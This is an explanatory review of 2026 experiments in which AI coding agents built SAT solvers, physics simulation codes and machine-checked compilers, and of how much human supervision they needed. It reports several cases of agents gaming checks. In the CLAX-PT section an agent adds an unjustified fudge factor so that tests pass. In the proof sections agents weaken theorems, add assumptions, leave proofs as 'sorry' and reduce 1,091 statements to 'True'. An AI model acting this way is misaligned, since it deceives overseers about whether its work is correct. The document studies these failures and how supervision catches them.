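CoreForge's problem of getting correct answers from the wrong algorithm matters much less for a specialised solver, which does not have to follow any particular paper. If it uses an unexpected method and its answers pass the check, only its speed remains in question.

Checking confirms that an answer is right for the formula, but the formula may not describe the user's real problem correctly. A crash that doesn't hurt a benchmark score still matters to a user who urgently needs the answer. A checker also examines only the answer, so code that nobody has read should still run in isolation in case it does something else. Many real systems skip checking because it takes time. On the original ORFS circuits, the specialist was 2.2 times faster than the existing tool when its answers weren't checked and about 1.6 times slower when they were.

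Few kinds of software meet the third condition as well as SAT solving does. Lossless compression is one, since a program can decompress the file and compare it with the original. The researchers also suggest compilers, with a tool that checks whether each compiled program still does what its source code requires. Their counterexample is operating systems, because there is no comparable way to check that a specialised one is correct. SMT and MaxSAT solvers should qualify in principle, but only if they produce proofs. LLM2SMT produced proofs for about 7% of its attempts, and CoreForge's tests relied on fuzzing and comparison with known results.

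### The human work that remained

The most important human contribution was the idea of specialisation. People chose a task that met the three conditions and explained in the prompt how to approach it. They told the agent to "reverse-engineer this family's encoding" and solve the underlying problem directly, and they suggested methods to consider, including matching, dynamic programming, Gaussian elimination and the use of symmetry. They also set out the order of work, from surveying the training formulas to measuring repeatedly, and told the agent to fix invalid proofs and crashes before seeking small speed gains.

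This is strategic advice, although it came before the run and was the same for every family. It seems to have mattered, since agents in pilot runs with a simpler prompt more often tried to build general-purpose solvers, and the researchers added instructions to prevent this. The agents therefore worked without people during individual runs, but they did not have to find the overall strategy themselves.

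The pilot runs exposed other problems that people had to correct. Many agents misunderstood the ten-minute limit and wrote solvers that gave up just before it, so the researchers reworded the instruction. They also installed common command-line tools that the agents kept trying to use, and replaced a crashing part of the evaluator. The researchers used language models to help search the transcripts for such problems, but decided themselves what to change.

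The researchers also built the server that ran and measured the solvers and kept the hidden formulas away from the agents. Afterwards they audited the transcripts and code, again with language models, and reviewed the suspicious cases themselves. They found seven invalid runs and repeated them.

All this took expertise, but the human effort did not grow with the number of solvers. The same prompt and server were used for 567 runs, whereas Martins had to write new prompts and judge new results throughout the work on a single program. If the setup works for the next family of formulas, building another specialised solver would take almost no human time.

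### How far this overturns the 2025 finding

With only general advice, agents in the experiment identified the hidden mathematical problems in many families and chose suitable methods for them. This refutes the general claim that agents need a person to choose the strategy when they write a SAT solver. The claim goes back to SATLUTION's semi-automated workflow of 2025, a year before the experiment.

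Better models are probably part of the reason. In a May 2026 pilot, Green and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote working specialised solvers, while smaller and open-weight models took longer and failed more often on the same kind of task.

The task was also easier than SATLUTION's in that each solver had to handle only one family of formulas. SATLUTION's agents had to improve a single solver on 400 mixed formulas, where a change that helps with one kind can slow down another. A specialised solver for rook puzzles can beat Kissat by a wide margin on those puzzles and still be useless for everything else. The competition entry comes closest to showing whether agents can improve general solvers without human steering, but too little is known about how people contributed to it.

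The length of the work may matter as much. People began to steer SATLUTION only late in its long run, whereas the specialists' agents stopped after two hours of active time. Within that limit, Green and colleagues found that the result depended much more on the family than on the effort. Agents that work for weeks might still run out of good ideas, but this experiment was too short to show whether they would.

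A fair test of steering would give the same model the same task with and without an expert adviser. It could start with the 68 families on which the specialised solvers did not win. If the expert could point out structure that all three agents had missed, steering would still be valuable for this kind of work. If not, those formulas may be better suited to a general solver.

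## Simulation codes for astrophysics and cosmology

A separate program can check a SAT solver's answer, but no comparable check exists for a simulation of gas or galaxies. Such a code replaces continuous equations with arithmetic on a finite grid, so its results are only approximate even when it has no bugs. Developers test it on problems with known solutions, on finer and finer grids, or against another code, and then have to decide how closely the results must agree. These tests can fail to reveal a wrong or missing term if it has little effect on their results. Two researchers who supervised coding agents in 2026 found and described faults of this kind.

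Researchers often check a code by refining the grid. In a second-order method, halving the width of the cells cuts the error to about a quarter. Leidi, Andrassy and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of high-order Godunov-type methods*, point out that the order gives no information about the size of the error on a given grid. A drop from 0.4% to 0.1% and a drop from 40% to 10% both show second-order convergence. Turbulent flows are harder to check because tiny differences grow until two correct runs no longer match cell by cell, so researchers have to compare averages, such as the energy in eddies of each size.

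### Aether.jl: 60 sessions, 40 with interventions

Aether.jl simulates gas, magnetic fields and dust, for example in the turbulent clouds between stars or the discs in which planets form. *Aether.jl* (Ho, 2026) describes how one researcher and several agents wrote the code from scratch in the programming language Julia. The agents were Claude Code and Codex, running models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The development log covers 60 sessions between 8 July and 30 August 2026.

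The result is fast enough for research. It updated 709 million cells per second in a gas-flow benchmark, compared with a published 614 million for AthenaK, a C++ code, on the same type of graphics processor. Ho had already developed similar software, the Julia package MHDFlows. Work on MHDFlows' *Ananke.jl*, an earlier fluid code for graphics processors, began in December 2022.

Each part of Aether.jl went through the same steps:

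1. Design. Ho and an agent discuss the interfaces and data layout without writing code, and record the decisions in a design document.
2. Implementation. A fresh session starts from that document. The agent proposes a plan, waits for approval, writes the code and its tests, and runs the full test suite.
3. Review. A new session, or an agent built on a different model, compares the changes with the design document and the project's rules.
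4. Record. The agent writes a journal entry with the model version, the main prompts and every human correction. A script rejects any code change that arrives without an entry.
5. Approval. Ho reads the entry and decides whether the physics is right and whether to keep the change. Mistakes that seem likely to recur become new rules, which later agents load automatically.

Ho accepted the agent's work without correction in 20 of the 60 sessions. In 12, Ho steered or overruled the agent at the design stage, and in 27, Ho corrected or redirected it during code review. The remaining session produced a change that Ho merged and later removed completely. The log sorts the 40 sessions that needed human input by their main problem:

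- software architecture: 13
- physics and numerical methods: 12
- naming, documentation and the scope of the work: 9
- graphics processors and parallel runs: 6

So only one session in five mainly needed help with physics or numerical methods. Many of the other interventions kept the code simple. One agent proposed a dynamic task scheduler where a fixed sequence of steps was enough. Agents also merged the loops for different kinds of dust, which made the code harder to compare with the equations without making it faster. A fully automated run might have produced correct results with these designs, but the code would have become harder to maintain.

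Some mistakes needed correcting only a few times. In three consecutive sessions, the agent put checks of the user's settings inside the main time-stepping loop, where they slowed down every step. Ho then added a rule that allows such checks only during setup, and reports that the mistake stopped. Changes to the rules or design documents came out of 38 sessions, so part of the human effort went into preparing for later sessions. Such rules work best for mistakes that somebody has already seen.

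### A correction that cancelled itself out

One of the 60 sessions produced a fault that standard tests could not detect, in a routine for slow flows. Codes like Aether.jl divide space into cells and store the average density, velocity and pressure of each one. At every boundary between two cells, a routine called a Riemann solver calculates how much mass, momentum and energy crosses. For this it needs the pressure at the boundary, which Leidi and colleagues write, for gas without magnetic fields, as

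p* = ½(pL + pR) − ½ρc(uR − uL)

Here pL and pR are the pressures on the left and right, uL and uR the velocities, ρ the average density and c the speed of sound. The first term is the average pressure, and the second is artificial damping. When gas from the two sides converges, uR is smaller than uL, so the second term raises the pressure and resists the compression, which keeps the simulation stable.

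In slow flows, the damping is far too strong. Real pressure variations shrink in proportion to the square of the Mach number M (the flow speed divided by the speed of sound), but the damping shrinks only in proportion to M. Minoshima and Miyoshi (2021), in *A low-dissipation HLLD approximate Riemann solver*, add that a velocity difference across a boundary does not always mean the gas is being compressed, because rotating gas produces one too. They multiply the damping by a factor φ = χ(2 − χ). Without magnetic fields, χ is the local Mach number, capped at 1.

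The following example sets ρ and c to 1 and assumes that the gas on the two sides is converging, with a velocity difference of one-tenth of the flow speed.

| Mach number | Real pressure variation (about M²) | Damping before correction | φ | Damping after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.19 | 0.00095 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0199 | 0.00001 |

Without the correction, the damping is half as large as the real variation at Mach 0.1 and five times as large at Mach 0.01. With it, the damping stays at about a tenth of the real variation at both Mach numbers.

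An agent ported the magnetic version of this solver to Aether.jl but left out a pressure term, which cancelled the correction to the momentum. This probably happened because there are two ways to calculate the momentum crossing a boundary. One inserts p* directly. The other adds the change across a sound wave to the momentum flow in one of the cells, and its formula does not contain p*. Both give the same result in the original solver, but they differ once φ has changed p*, so code that uses the second formula has to add the difference between the new pressure and the old one. At Mach 0.01 in the example, that difference is −0.00049. Without it, the momentum still contains the full damping of 0.0005, even though the program calculates φ correctly. Leidi and colleagues insert p* directly, which makes the correction trivial to add.

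The port passed the standard shock tests because the correction hardly affects their results, so a port without a working correction would pass too. In the Sod shock tube, which Ho calls the standard first test, a barrier between gas at pressure 1 and gas at pressure 0.1 disappears. Behind the resulting shock, the gas moves at roughly 0.7 to 0.9 times the speed of sound, so φ is above 0.9 and the damping barely changes. Minoshima and Miyoshi found the corrected and original solvers indistinguishable on shock tubes and on the Orszag–Tang vortex, a standard test with magnetic fields.

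A finer grid would probably not have exposed the fault either. With its correction cancelled, the new solver behaves much like the older one, which is a legitimate method. Leidi and colleagues tested 18 combinations of methods, with and without a correction of this kind, and at Mach 0.01 all of them approached the same flow pattern on a fine enough grid. The correction affects how fine that grid has to be. Across the 18 combinations, which also varied in other ways, the computation needed to reach a given accuracy differed by almost four orders of magnitude. As with parts of CoreForge, the code can give the right answers without implementing the algorithm in the paper.

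Ho writes that catching the defect required checking the algebra line by line against the paper. A suitable test could probably also have revealed that there was a defect, but not its location. Minoshima and Miyoshi simulated two layers of gas sliding slowly past each other, where small waves grow at a known rate. The corrected solver matched this rate on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, while the original needed 256 by 256.

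In another such test in Ho's paper, a large vortex breaks up into smaller ones. After rescaling, the energy should decay the same way at Mach 0.1 and Mach 0.01. With the corrected solver for gas without magnetic fields, the two decay rates agreed to within 1% of their peak. With the uncorrected solver, the peak was 32% higher at Mach 0.01 and occurred in half the scaled time. A person has to understand the correction's purpose to think of this test, but an agent can then run it after every change.

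Human programmers can also struggle with this correction. *DISPATCH methods* (2022), which presents a related solver, reports that first attempts at a simple modification like Minoshima and Miyoshi's brought no significant improvement. The developers could see this because they were testing flows as slow as Mach 0.001.

### A crash with no software bug

In another of Ho's examples, a three-dimensional simulation of turbulent, magnetised gas crashed while running on several graphics processors. The agent reasonably began by searching the crash logs for a software bug, but the cause was an interaction between the numerical method and the physics.

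To estimate the values at a cell's edges, the code fits a curve through the averages of neighbouring cells. Near a sharp jump, a high-order curve can overshoot, giving values higher or lower than any in the surrounding gas. Leidi and colleagues measured overshoots of 8% and 17% for two simple methods that do nothing to prevent them. In the Aether.jl run, the overshoots caused a runaway in the magnetic field. Ho switched to a method that cannot overshoot and to a more stable way of calculating how the gas cools.

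No line of code was wrong here, so debugging tools alone would have found little. The best repair also depends on the simulation. Leidi and colleagues found that methods that suppress overshoots tend to create artificial sound waves in slow flows. Ho concludes that the diagnosis required a physicist. The example shows that the agent was looking in the wrong place, but not how long it would have kept looking there or whether another model would have done better.

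### A cosmology code with a reference implementation

Aether.jl had to rely on many separate tests, but the second project had an existing program to copy from. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the development of CLAX-PT, which predicts how strongly galaxies cluster at different scales. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus models over 12 working days and 57 sessions in spring 2026. The finished module has about 2,100 lines, and most of its results agree to within about 1% with those of CLASS-PT, an established C program. Unlike CLASS-PT, it can also calculate how its predictions change with each input, which is useful for fitting models to data.

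Nguyen generated reference data from CLASS-PT and had tests ready before the agent wrote each function. A changelog recorded what each session had tried, so that later sessions could consult it. Tests printed only a few lines to save space in the context window, and several sessions could explore different explanations for a fault in parallel. The rules also banned "fudge factors", numbers with no physical meaning that are added only to make a test pass.

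The paper lists 15 issues and reports that the agent resolved ten of them alone. Typical faults included a matrix stored by rows instead of columns, a grid with linear instead of logarithmic spacing, and incomplete tables of coefficients. When a test against CLASS-PT exposed such a fault, the agent compared intermediate values in the two programs to find where they diverged, and the correction followed directly from the reference code. Nguyen sped up two more repairs by noticing that some results had the wrong overall size, which comparisons of the curves' shapes had not revealed.

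For the remaining three issues, Nguyen considers human judgement essential. All three concern the same physical effect.

### The fault that lasted 33 sessions

Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart. This shows up as small wiggles in the power spectrum, which measures the strength of clustering at each scale. Large-scale flows of matter have since blurred the pattern, so anyone predicting the power spectrum has to damp the wiggles.

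Surveys estimate a galaxy's distance from its redshift, which also depends on the galaxy's own motion towards or away from us. The motion distorts the map along the line of sight and makes the damping stronger in that direction. CLAX-PT needs the formula

Σ²(μ) = (1 + f(2 + f)μ²)σv² + f²μ²(μ² − 1)σBAO²

The wiggles shrink by a factor of e^(−k²Σ²), where k is larger for smaller scales and the two σ terms measure the blurring. Across the line of sight (μ = 0), Σ² equals σv². Along it (μ = 1), Σ² equals (1 + f)²σv², where f describes how fast structures grow. If f is 0.7, Σ² is 2.89 times as large along the line of sight as across it, so at a scale where 61% of a wiggle survives across the line of sight, only about 24% survives along it.

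Cosmologists summarise the dependence on direction in a few numbers called multipoles, beginning with the average over all directions. The agent had chosen a design that calculates each multipole from a fixed table of coefficients. A fixed table can give the exact result only if the damping is the same in every direction, because the code can then factor the damping out of the average and compute the rest in advance.

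A simplified example with two directions shows why adjusting the numbers did not help. Suppose a signal has strength 1 across the line of sight and 4 along it. With the damping above, these become 0.61 and 0.94, so the average is about 0.78 and the difference 0.33. A single damping factor for both directions cannot match both values. A factor of 0.31 gives the right average but a difference of 0.93, while a factor of 0.11 gives the right difference but an average of 0.28.

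The agent faced the same conflict with six multipoles. After about 24 sessions, the spectra that ignore these distortions were correct, but the multipoles had errors of 8% to 86%. For the next 33 sessions, the agent changed coefficients, added angular terms and compared matrices with the reference. Nguyen reports that each change improved one multipole and made another worse. The changelog kept the agent from repeating attempts, but each new attempt used the same unsuitable design. The stall lasted only about four days, according to the dates in the paper's appendix.

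Comparisons with the reference implementation, CLASS-PT, revealed the errors throughout, and its code also contained the solution. CLASS-PT has two ways of calculating the multipoles, a simple one with equal damping in all directions and a more complex one with direction-dependent damping. The agent had found both at the start and picked the simple one, which seemed sufficient because the tests did not involve the geometric distortions that the complex one was also designed for. It did not revisit this choice when the tests kept failing. When Nguyen told it that the architecture might be wrong and asked it to reconsider instead of tuning coefficients, the agent defended its design and kept tuning them.

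Progress came when Nguyen pointed out that the damping depends on direction. The agent then recognised that the second method in CLASS-PT was the relevant one, and in a single session it rebuilt the calculation:

1. Choose a set of values of μ, from across the line of sight to along it.
2. Calculate the full power spectrum for each value, with the damping for that direction.
3. Combine the results in a weighted sum to obtain each multipole.

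The errors fell to between 1% and 2%, and four of the six multipoles were immediately accurate to better than 1%. Nguyen attributes this to the physical concept in the hint, but the paper also states that the physicist proposed the redesign itself, including adding up the results for different directions. In a separate log from the previous day, Nguyen requests a similar arrangement in another part of the analysis, which supports this account. The agent's contribution was to connect the hint with code it had already surveyed and to implement the new design quickly.

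It is also unclear whether the agent needed the physics. An instruction such as "Try the other method in CLASS-PT" contains no physical concept and might have worked as well. Nguyen did not test this and names it as a limitation.

### A tuned number that passed every test

After the redesign, two of the nine spectra still had errors of 1% to 2%. The agent traced the errors to a formula for the damped wiggles. It multiplied one of the formula's terms by a new parameter α and tried values between 0 and 1. With α = 0.27, all nine spectra came within 1% of the reference, and the agent saved the change.

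α was the kind of number that the rule against fudge factors was meant to exclude. The agent did not report a violation because it treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula. Nguyen asked what α corresponded to in the theory, or whether it came from CLASS-PT, and the agent confirmed that neither contained it. Nguyen then suggested using the direction-dependent damping in this part of the calculation too. The fix took three lines of code and needed no tuned parameter, and all nine spectra passed. According to the paper's appendix, α was removed only 50 minutes after it was added.

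Comparison with a reference implementation cannot reveal such a patch on the data used for tuning, because the agent chose the number to match those data. Tests with other values of the cosmological parameters should work better, but the project had used some from the beginning and they did not expose α. The patch was clearly unjustified, and Nguyen states that α = 0.27 would give wrong predictions for any other cosmology, but does not report how large the errors would be.

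Setting α to 0 raised errors above 1% even in spectra that had been correct before, which suggested that the parameter was compensating for a fault elsewhere. Nguyen proposes running this check automatically for every tuned number and asking the agent each time what the number means. The agent answered that question correctly as soon as somebody asked, so a fixed rule might replace the supervisor in this case.

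### Session logs as evidence

Both projects published records of what the supervisor did, so they are more informative than SATLUTION, whose team released no log of its interventions. However, the two projects' headline figures measure different things.

| | Aether.jl | CLAX-PT |
|---|---|---|
| What the authors counted | Sessions | Issues |
| Total | 60 | 15 |
| Cases with human help | 40 | 5 |
| When they recorded who did what | Before each code change | Afterwards, largely from memory |
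| Main standard of correctness | Exact solutions, finer grids, symmetry | CLASS-PT |

Human help was necessary in two-thirds of the cases in Aether.jl and one-third in the other project, but this does not mean Aether.jl's agents were less capable. Ho reviewed every change and counted corrections to names and documentation. Nguyen stepped in only when the agent had been stuck for several sessions, and counted mainly faults in the results. A session can also contain several corrections, or a single trivial one.

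The Aether.jl journal is the better kind of record because it names the model, quotes prompts and is unlikely to become outdated as the code changes. Its weakness is that the agents wrote the entries about their own mistakes. Ho read these entries before approving each change, but an agent may describe a serious misunderstanding as a small adjustment, and a busy supervisor may approve the entry anyway.

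Nguyen's development log lists the technical repairs but not who proposed them. The session transcripts no longer existed when Nguyen wanted to check them, so the classification depends on Nguyen's memory and a review by the agent. The appendix notes this limitation and rates only two of its 15 entries as high-confidence. A second classification from the same log assigned the same level of human help to 12 of the 15.

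The count of ten issues resolved by the agent is also slightly generous. According to the appendix, it includes the introduction of α = 0.27, which Nguyen had to reject, so nine would be fairer. The main text and the appendix disagree about one of the two repairs that Nguyen sped up. These problems make "two-thirds without help" only a rough figure, but they don't affect the account of the long stall.

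### What is missing without an unsupervised run

Each project had one supervisor, who also wrote the paper and judged which interventions mattered. Neither project repeated the work without a supervisor, so we cannot measure how much time the interventions saved or how many faults would have remained without them. The closest comparison is the 33-session stall, in which the agent worked with little guidance and failed. But this was one attempt at one problem, and later sessions inherited the code and notes of earlier ones. Several fresh agents, given only the task and the reference code, might have chosen the other method immediately.

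The records also contain little evidence about bad advice from supervisors. Nguyen observed no case in which the physicist's intuition was wrong or less efficient than the agent's own approach, and attributes this to selection, since the physicist intervened when the agent was already stuck. In 12 sessions in Ho's log, a person steered or overruled the agent's design, but nobody built the rejected designs to see how they performed.

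Nguyen's broader conclusion, that the supervision protocol and not the model's capability decided whether the code was trustworthy, goes further than the evidence. To separate the two, Nguyen would have had to vary one and keep the other the same. Ho's agents ran on newer models a few months later and still made errors that passed standard tests. Because the software was different and much larger, this is only weak evidence that better models had not removed the problem by August 2026.

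Researchers could test this directly with fairly few resources. They could give current agents the CLAX-PT code as it stood when progress stalled, with the same tests and no supervisor, and compare the effects of a general request to reconsider, a pointer to the second method in CLASS-PT, and the hint about damping. They would have to keep the agents away from the finished code and the paper, since both are now public.

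## Verified compilers and machine-checked code

Aether.jl and CLAX-PT both passed tests that could not reveal their faults. Some software allows a stronger check, a mathematical proof that the program behaves correctly on every input. In 2026, several researchers had agents write both the program and the proof. A checked proof rules out many hidden errors, but an agent that cannot prove a theorem may change the theorem instead.

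### What a machine-checked proof establishes

*Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) explains that a proof assistant is a program that checks proofs. The user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language, and the assistant accepts the proof only if it proves the statement. Two widely used assistants are Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, in which most of LLM2SMT's proof certificates failed. An accepted proof covers every input the statement applies to, whereas a test covers only one. As with a checked UNSAT certificate, nobody has to trust the reasoning that produced the proof.

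Somebody still has to choose the right statement to prove. For an UNSAT certificate this is easy, because the statement is always that the given formula has no solution. It takes more thought for a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions. Suppose a compiler simplifies every whole-number product e × 0 to 0. If e contains a division by zero, the original program stops with an error, but the compiled one carries on. A theorem that covers only programs that finish normally would allow this simplification, and one that also covers errors would not, though either theorem could have a flawless proof.

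A verified compiler comes with a proof that its translation preserves the program's behaviour. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler written and verified in Rocq. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises CompCert's guarantee: if compilation succeeds, every observable behaviour of the assembly program is one that the C program allows. The exception is undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array, after which the compiled program may do anything. The guarantee also doesn't cover parsing, assembling or linking. It relies on formal descriptions of C and the processor, and if either is wrong, the proof applies to a language or machine that differs from the real one.

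Even a correct guarantee of this kind can be empty, because a compiler that rejects every program satisfies it.

### Axon: four kinds of checking

Martin Rinard of MIT and the National University of Singapore supervised Claude Code as it wrote Axon, a compiler for a small language inspired by Fortran. The work took 34 days and produced about 38,000 lines of Lean, of which 31,000 state and prove theorems. One theorem shows that the compiler always produces assembly code for a well-formed program, so its guarantee cannot hold merely because it produces no code. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes how four kinds of checking complemented one another.

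- Testing found common bugs before the agent spent hours on a proof. It also exposed the use of x18, a processor register that macOS reserves. Axon's formal model describes the processor but not the operating system, so a proof could easily have missed this.
- Verification covers the basic route from parsed source code to assembly. One proof failed because the compiler generated no code for copying certain floating-point variables, a rare case that tests had not caught.
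- Credible compilation covers most of the optimisations, which have no correctness proofs of their own. Each one produces a certificate that the original and optimised programs behave alike. A verified checker examines it, and the compiler discards any change that fails.
- Audits cover what the proofs cannot, including the language definition, the processor model, the parser and the code that prints the assembly.

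Credible compilation applies the principle behind proof-checked SAT solving to compilers. One early optimisation moved constant assignments out of loops, on the false assumption that a variable assigned a constant in a loop keeps that value throughout. The checker rejected the change for loops that assigned several constants to the same variable, but could still accept it elsewhere. The agent could also change optimisations freely. It proposed a new register allocation rule that made some programs up to 1.85 times faster, and implemented it within minutes without changing any proofs.

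The audits were the least thorough of the checks. Rinard did not read the verified code, since verification was meant to make that unnecessary, and only scanned the roughly 1,900 lines of definitions, parser and printer for plausibility. At least one definition is slightly wrong. Axon's model of a combined multiply-and-add instruction rounds the result twice, whereas the real processor rounds once. The paper acknowledges this mismatch. Because of it, the theorem does not guarantee the exact bits of such results on real hardware.

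### Where Axon's agent got stuck

The agent spent most of its time searching for proofs. It sometimes made no progress because it had defined the problem too narrowly and was trying to prove a property of the compiler's intermediate code that was very hard to prove, or false. The solution was often to change another part of the compiler. For instance, adding explicit types to temporary variables and checking them at an earlier stage made later theorems easier to prove. An agent that considers only the current theorem will not find such a change, however many proofs it tries.

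At other times the theorem was fine but the agent stuck to a proof strategy that didn't work. Rinard would ask why it was having difficulties, look for gaps in its explanation and ask whether another strategy might work. Sometimes this was enough for the agent to find a better one. CLAX-PT's agent, by contrast, had defended its design when Nguyen asked it to reconsider. Rinard needed some understanding of the proof to ask these questions, but did not give the agent a proof. The agent needed more specific help with the certificates for the loop optimisation, so Rinard described their structure and suggested printing information at the exact point of failure.

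When a proof became difficult, the agent also weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions, or left gaps marked "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), with a reason why this was acceptable.

*Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (Rinard, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment that measured how much supervision such proofs took. The agent implemented the same optimisations twice, once with certificates and once with full proofs.

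| Optimisation | With certificates | With full proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing unreachable code | 18 min, 1 prompt | 5 h 58 min, 21 prompts |
| The same, plus removing unused assignments | 1 h 5 min, 7 prompts | 8 h 11 min, 37 prompts |
| Computing constants in advance | 1 h 10 min, 15 prompts | 9 h 40 min, 59 prompts |

The times exclude work on the shared certificate checker. Including it narrows the gap, but full proofs still take about four times as long.

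Many of the extra sessions went into undoing the agent's shortcuts. The agent replaced unreachable instructions with "halt" instead of removing them, and it handled only three of nine kinds of assignment. It also chose slow algorithms because they were easier to reason about. Replacing one of them with an equally correct version made the analysis 137 times faster on average. Rinard's prompts were short, with a median of 42 characters, and much of the supervision was holding the agent to the original goal.

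Rinard believes many steps of the Axon project would have succeeded without supervision. For the other steps, the paper proposes an agent that notices when it is stuck and considers the problem more broadly, a procedure that adapts the size of each change to its difficulty, and clearer prompts that commit the agent to the full goal. Later projects went more smoothly when Rinard and the agent agreed on a goal and a written plan at the start. This suggests better setup can replace some steering, although Rinard did not try the same project without supervision.

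### Porting CompCert to Lean

CompCert4Lean is a much larger project. Between 11 August and 24 September 2026, one expert directed many agents in parallel as they translated CompCert's core from Rocq to Lean. The agents ran in Codex on GPT-5.6 Sol and, from 17 September, GPT-6 Astra. The original has about 149,000 lines in the relevant files, and its first version alone took about three person-years. A line-by-line translation was impossible because the two proof assistants have different libraries and partly different logic. The work had seven stages:

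1. Scope. The project covers the route from parsed C to assembly for x86-64 processors.
2. Risky choices. Agents tested designs on which everything else would depend. Rocq can define an infinite sequence of events directly as data, for example, but Lean cannot, so the agents represented it as a function that returns the event at each position.
3. Definitions. Agents translated 166 units in parallel, including the theorem statements, and left most proofs for later.
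4. Audit. Other agents compared the translations with the Rocq originals, and agents repaired the errors.
5. Automatic proof reconstruction. Agents worked on up to four related proofs at a time, with a limited number of attempts.
6. Guided sessions. The expert directed agents to the proofs that were still missing.
7. Integration. The team connected the verified core to a parser, an assembler and a linker, and tested the whole compiler.

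The audit came before most of the proofs because a mistake in a shared definition could have invalidated thousands of them. Its first round found 1,091 statements that agents had reduced to "True", so Lean would have accepted proofs of them that established nothing about the compiler. The build had not revealed the problem, partly because the command meant to compile the whole project was compiling only one file. Review and repair used about 59% of the recorded tokens. Wang and colleagues think they could have stopped earlier, since the last problem with wide consequences appeared in the third of eleven broad rounds.

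The final inventory contained 4,908 proof obligations (theorems and certificates that needed a proof). Of these, 170 were complete when automatic reconstruction began. The agents completed another 4,267, or 90% of the rest, before the expert stopped the process with 471 still open. Some work was still in the queue, so the 471 is not a count of proofs the agents were unable to complete.

### An expert who managed sessions

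In the guided sessions, the expert started a new session when the context grew long, decided whether to continue or regroup the work, allowed longer time limits and told agents to finish the proofs in particular files. The agents devised the proof strategies and supporting lemmas and completed all 471 proofs. According to the records, this stage took only two days and 1,279 tokens of human prompts, roughly a thousand words.

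This reverses the division of labour in SATLUTION, where people eventually supplied the strategy and agents the implementation. In CompCert4Lean, the agents did both, and the human input was mostly session management. Wang and colleagues classified all 1,071 substantive human messages:

- 951 concerned workflow, such as assigning proofs or scheduling reviews.
- 117 reviewed or discussed technical matters.
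- 3 gave technical direction.

The three directions contributed little to the proofs. One was a tentative suggestion for repairing the "True" statements, which the agent corrected. The other two concerned the register allocator. The expert suggested a fallback that the agents apparently never used, and later overruled an agent's plan to patch a prototype.

The tally probably understates the expert's influence. A question such as "why does this proof fail?" counted as review, so many of the questions that got Axon's agent unstuck would not have counted as technical direction either. Workflow messages could also involve serious judgement. The expert decided when the definitions were good enough to start the proofs and waived two planned checks at that point, although 25 of the 166 units lacked an accepted review. By contrast, a program could perhaps restart sessions by rule.

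### A theorem with missing assumptions

During the guided sessions, agents found a theorem that they could not prove because it was false. It concerned floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a whole number, the mantissa, times a power of two. A format has a precision p, the number of binary digits in the mantissa, and a limit E, such that all values must be below 2^E. According to the theorem, any number in standard form below 2^E passes a test of whether it fits the format.

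The Rocq original assumes that p is greater than 0 and less than E. The Lean version had lost both assumptions, because Lean does not automatically carry over an assumption from the surrounding section if the theorem never refers to it. The agents then found a counterexample:

- Take p = 2 and E = 1, which the original would not allow because p is greater than E.
- Take mantissa 1 and exponent 0, so the number is 1 × 2^0 = 1.
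- The number is below the limit, since 1 < 2^1.
- The test requires the exponent to be at most E − p = −1. The exponent is 0, so the number fails.

Lean checked the counterexample, which showed that the translated statement was wrong, not just hard to prove. The agents restored the two assumptions, and the statement then followed from an existing theorem.

The project's rules made this outcome more likely. Agents could not change a statement just because they had failed to prove it, and the integration check rejected any proof whose statement differed from the agreed one. A checked counterexample, however, was a valid reason to reopen the statement. Under such a rule, an agent's failure to prove something can lead to a better specification rather than a weaker one.

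Errors in the other direction are harder to find. If the Lean description of C treated too many programs as undefined, the compiler theorem would guarantee less but be easier to prove. The team compared intermediate code from the two compilers on more than 18,000 programs and found no differences, but Wang and colleagues point out that these tests would not detect such an error, which only the audits could find.

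### When the specification is the hard part

A mathematical project from March 2026 had a similar problem, but no original to compare with. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) describes how Claude Code wrote a Lean proof that a charged plasma in a steady state must have a uniform temperature and density, no electric field and a constant magnetic field. The agent kept adding difficult steps to the theorem as assumptions instead of proving them. The number of assumptions reached 42 before Ilin's repeated objections brought it down to 12. An agent free to add any assumption could prove anything by assuming the conclusion.

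The project took ten days, 229 human prompts and about 50 hours of supervision. An automatic loop ran 122 times, partly overnight, and was useful for tedious work. But the most important breakthroughs came in interactive sessions with direct guidance, because the unattended agent often repeated an approach that had already failed.

Neither Ilin nor the agent noticed that one symbol in the final theorem required the plasma's distribution to be analytic, a much stricter condition than the intended smoothness. Sébastien Gouëzel, a maintainer of Lean's mathematics library, spotted this as soon as Ilin announced the result. The error was easy to correct, but it had gone undetected through ten days of proof checking because the proof was valid for the narrower theorem.

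Spiwack met a related difficulty when an agent wrote a small verified SAT solver in Rocq. The goal was simple to specify, but the proof also needed an invariant, a condition that holds throughout the search. Spiwack's invariant was about 50 lines long and at first omitted some necessary conditions. The agent then spent a long time on proofs that could not succeed, though it produced counterexamples that helped reveal the gaps. A faulty invariant like this mainly wastes time because the proof fails, but an agent may succeed in proving a faulty top-level statement, which is more dangerous.

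The agent also altered specifications and assumed lemmas without proof. Spiwack recommends keeping the important statements apart from the proofs, so that changes to the statements stand out. The proof file had grown to over 7,000 lines, and Spiwack could no longer tell whether a slow agent was lost or working on a badly organised proof. A supervisor who has lost track of the work will find it difficult to steer the agent, even if every accepted proof is correct.

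### Whether the original explains the difference

CompCert gave the porting agents much of what people had to provide elsewhere: the definitions, the exact theorem statements and a working proof of each theorem. An auditor could catch a weakened statement by comparing it with the original, without first working out what the theorem should have been. This comparison was not possible for Axon or the plasma proof.

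A closely related proof helps an agent less than an exact original does. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (February 2026) had Claude Code verify the step of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq's own language, that names every intermediate result. Human experts had spent several months verifying an alternative to this step, and the agent used their proof as a template. The agent produced about 7,800 lines in 96 hours but still needed guidance.

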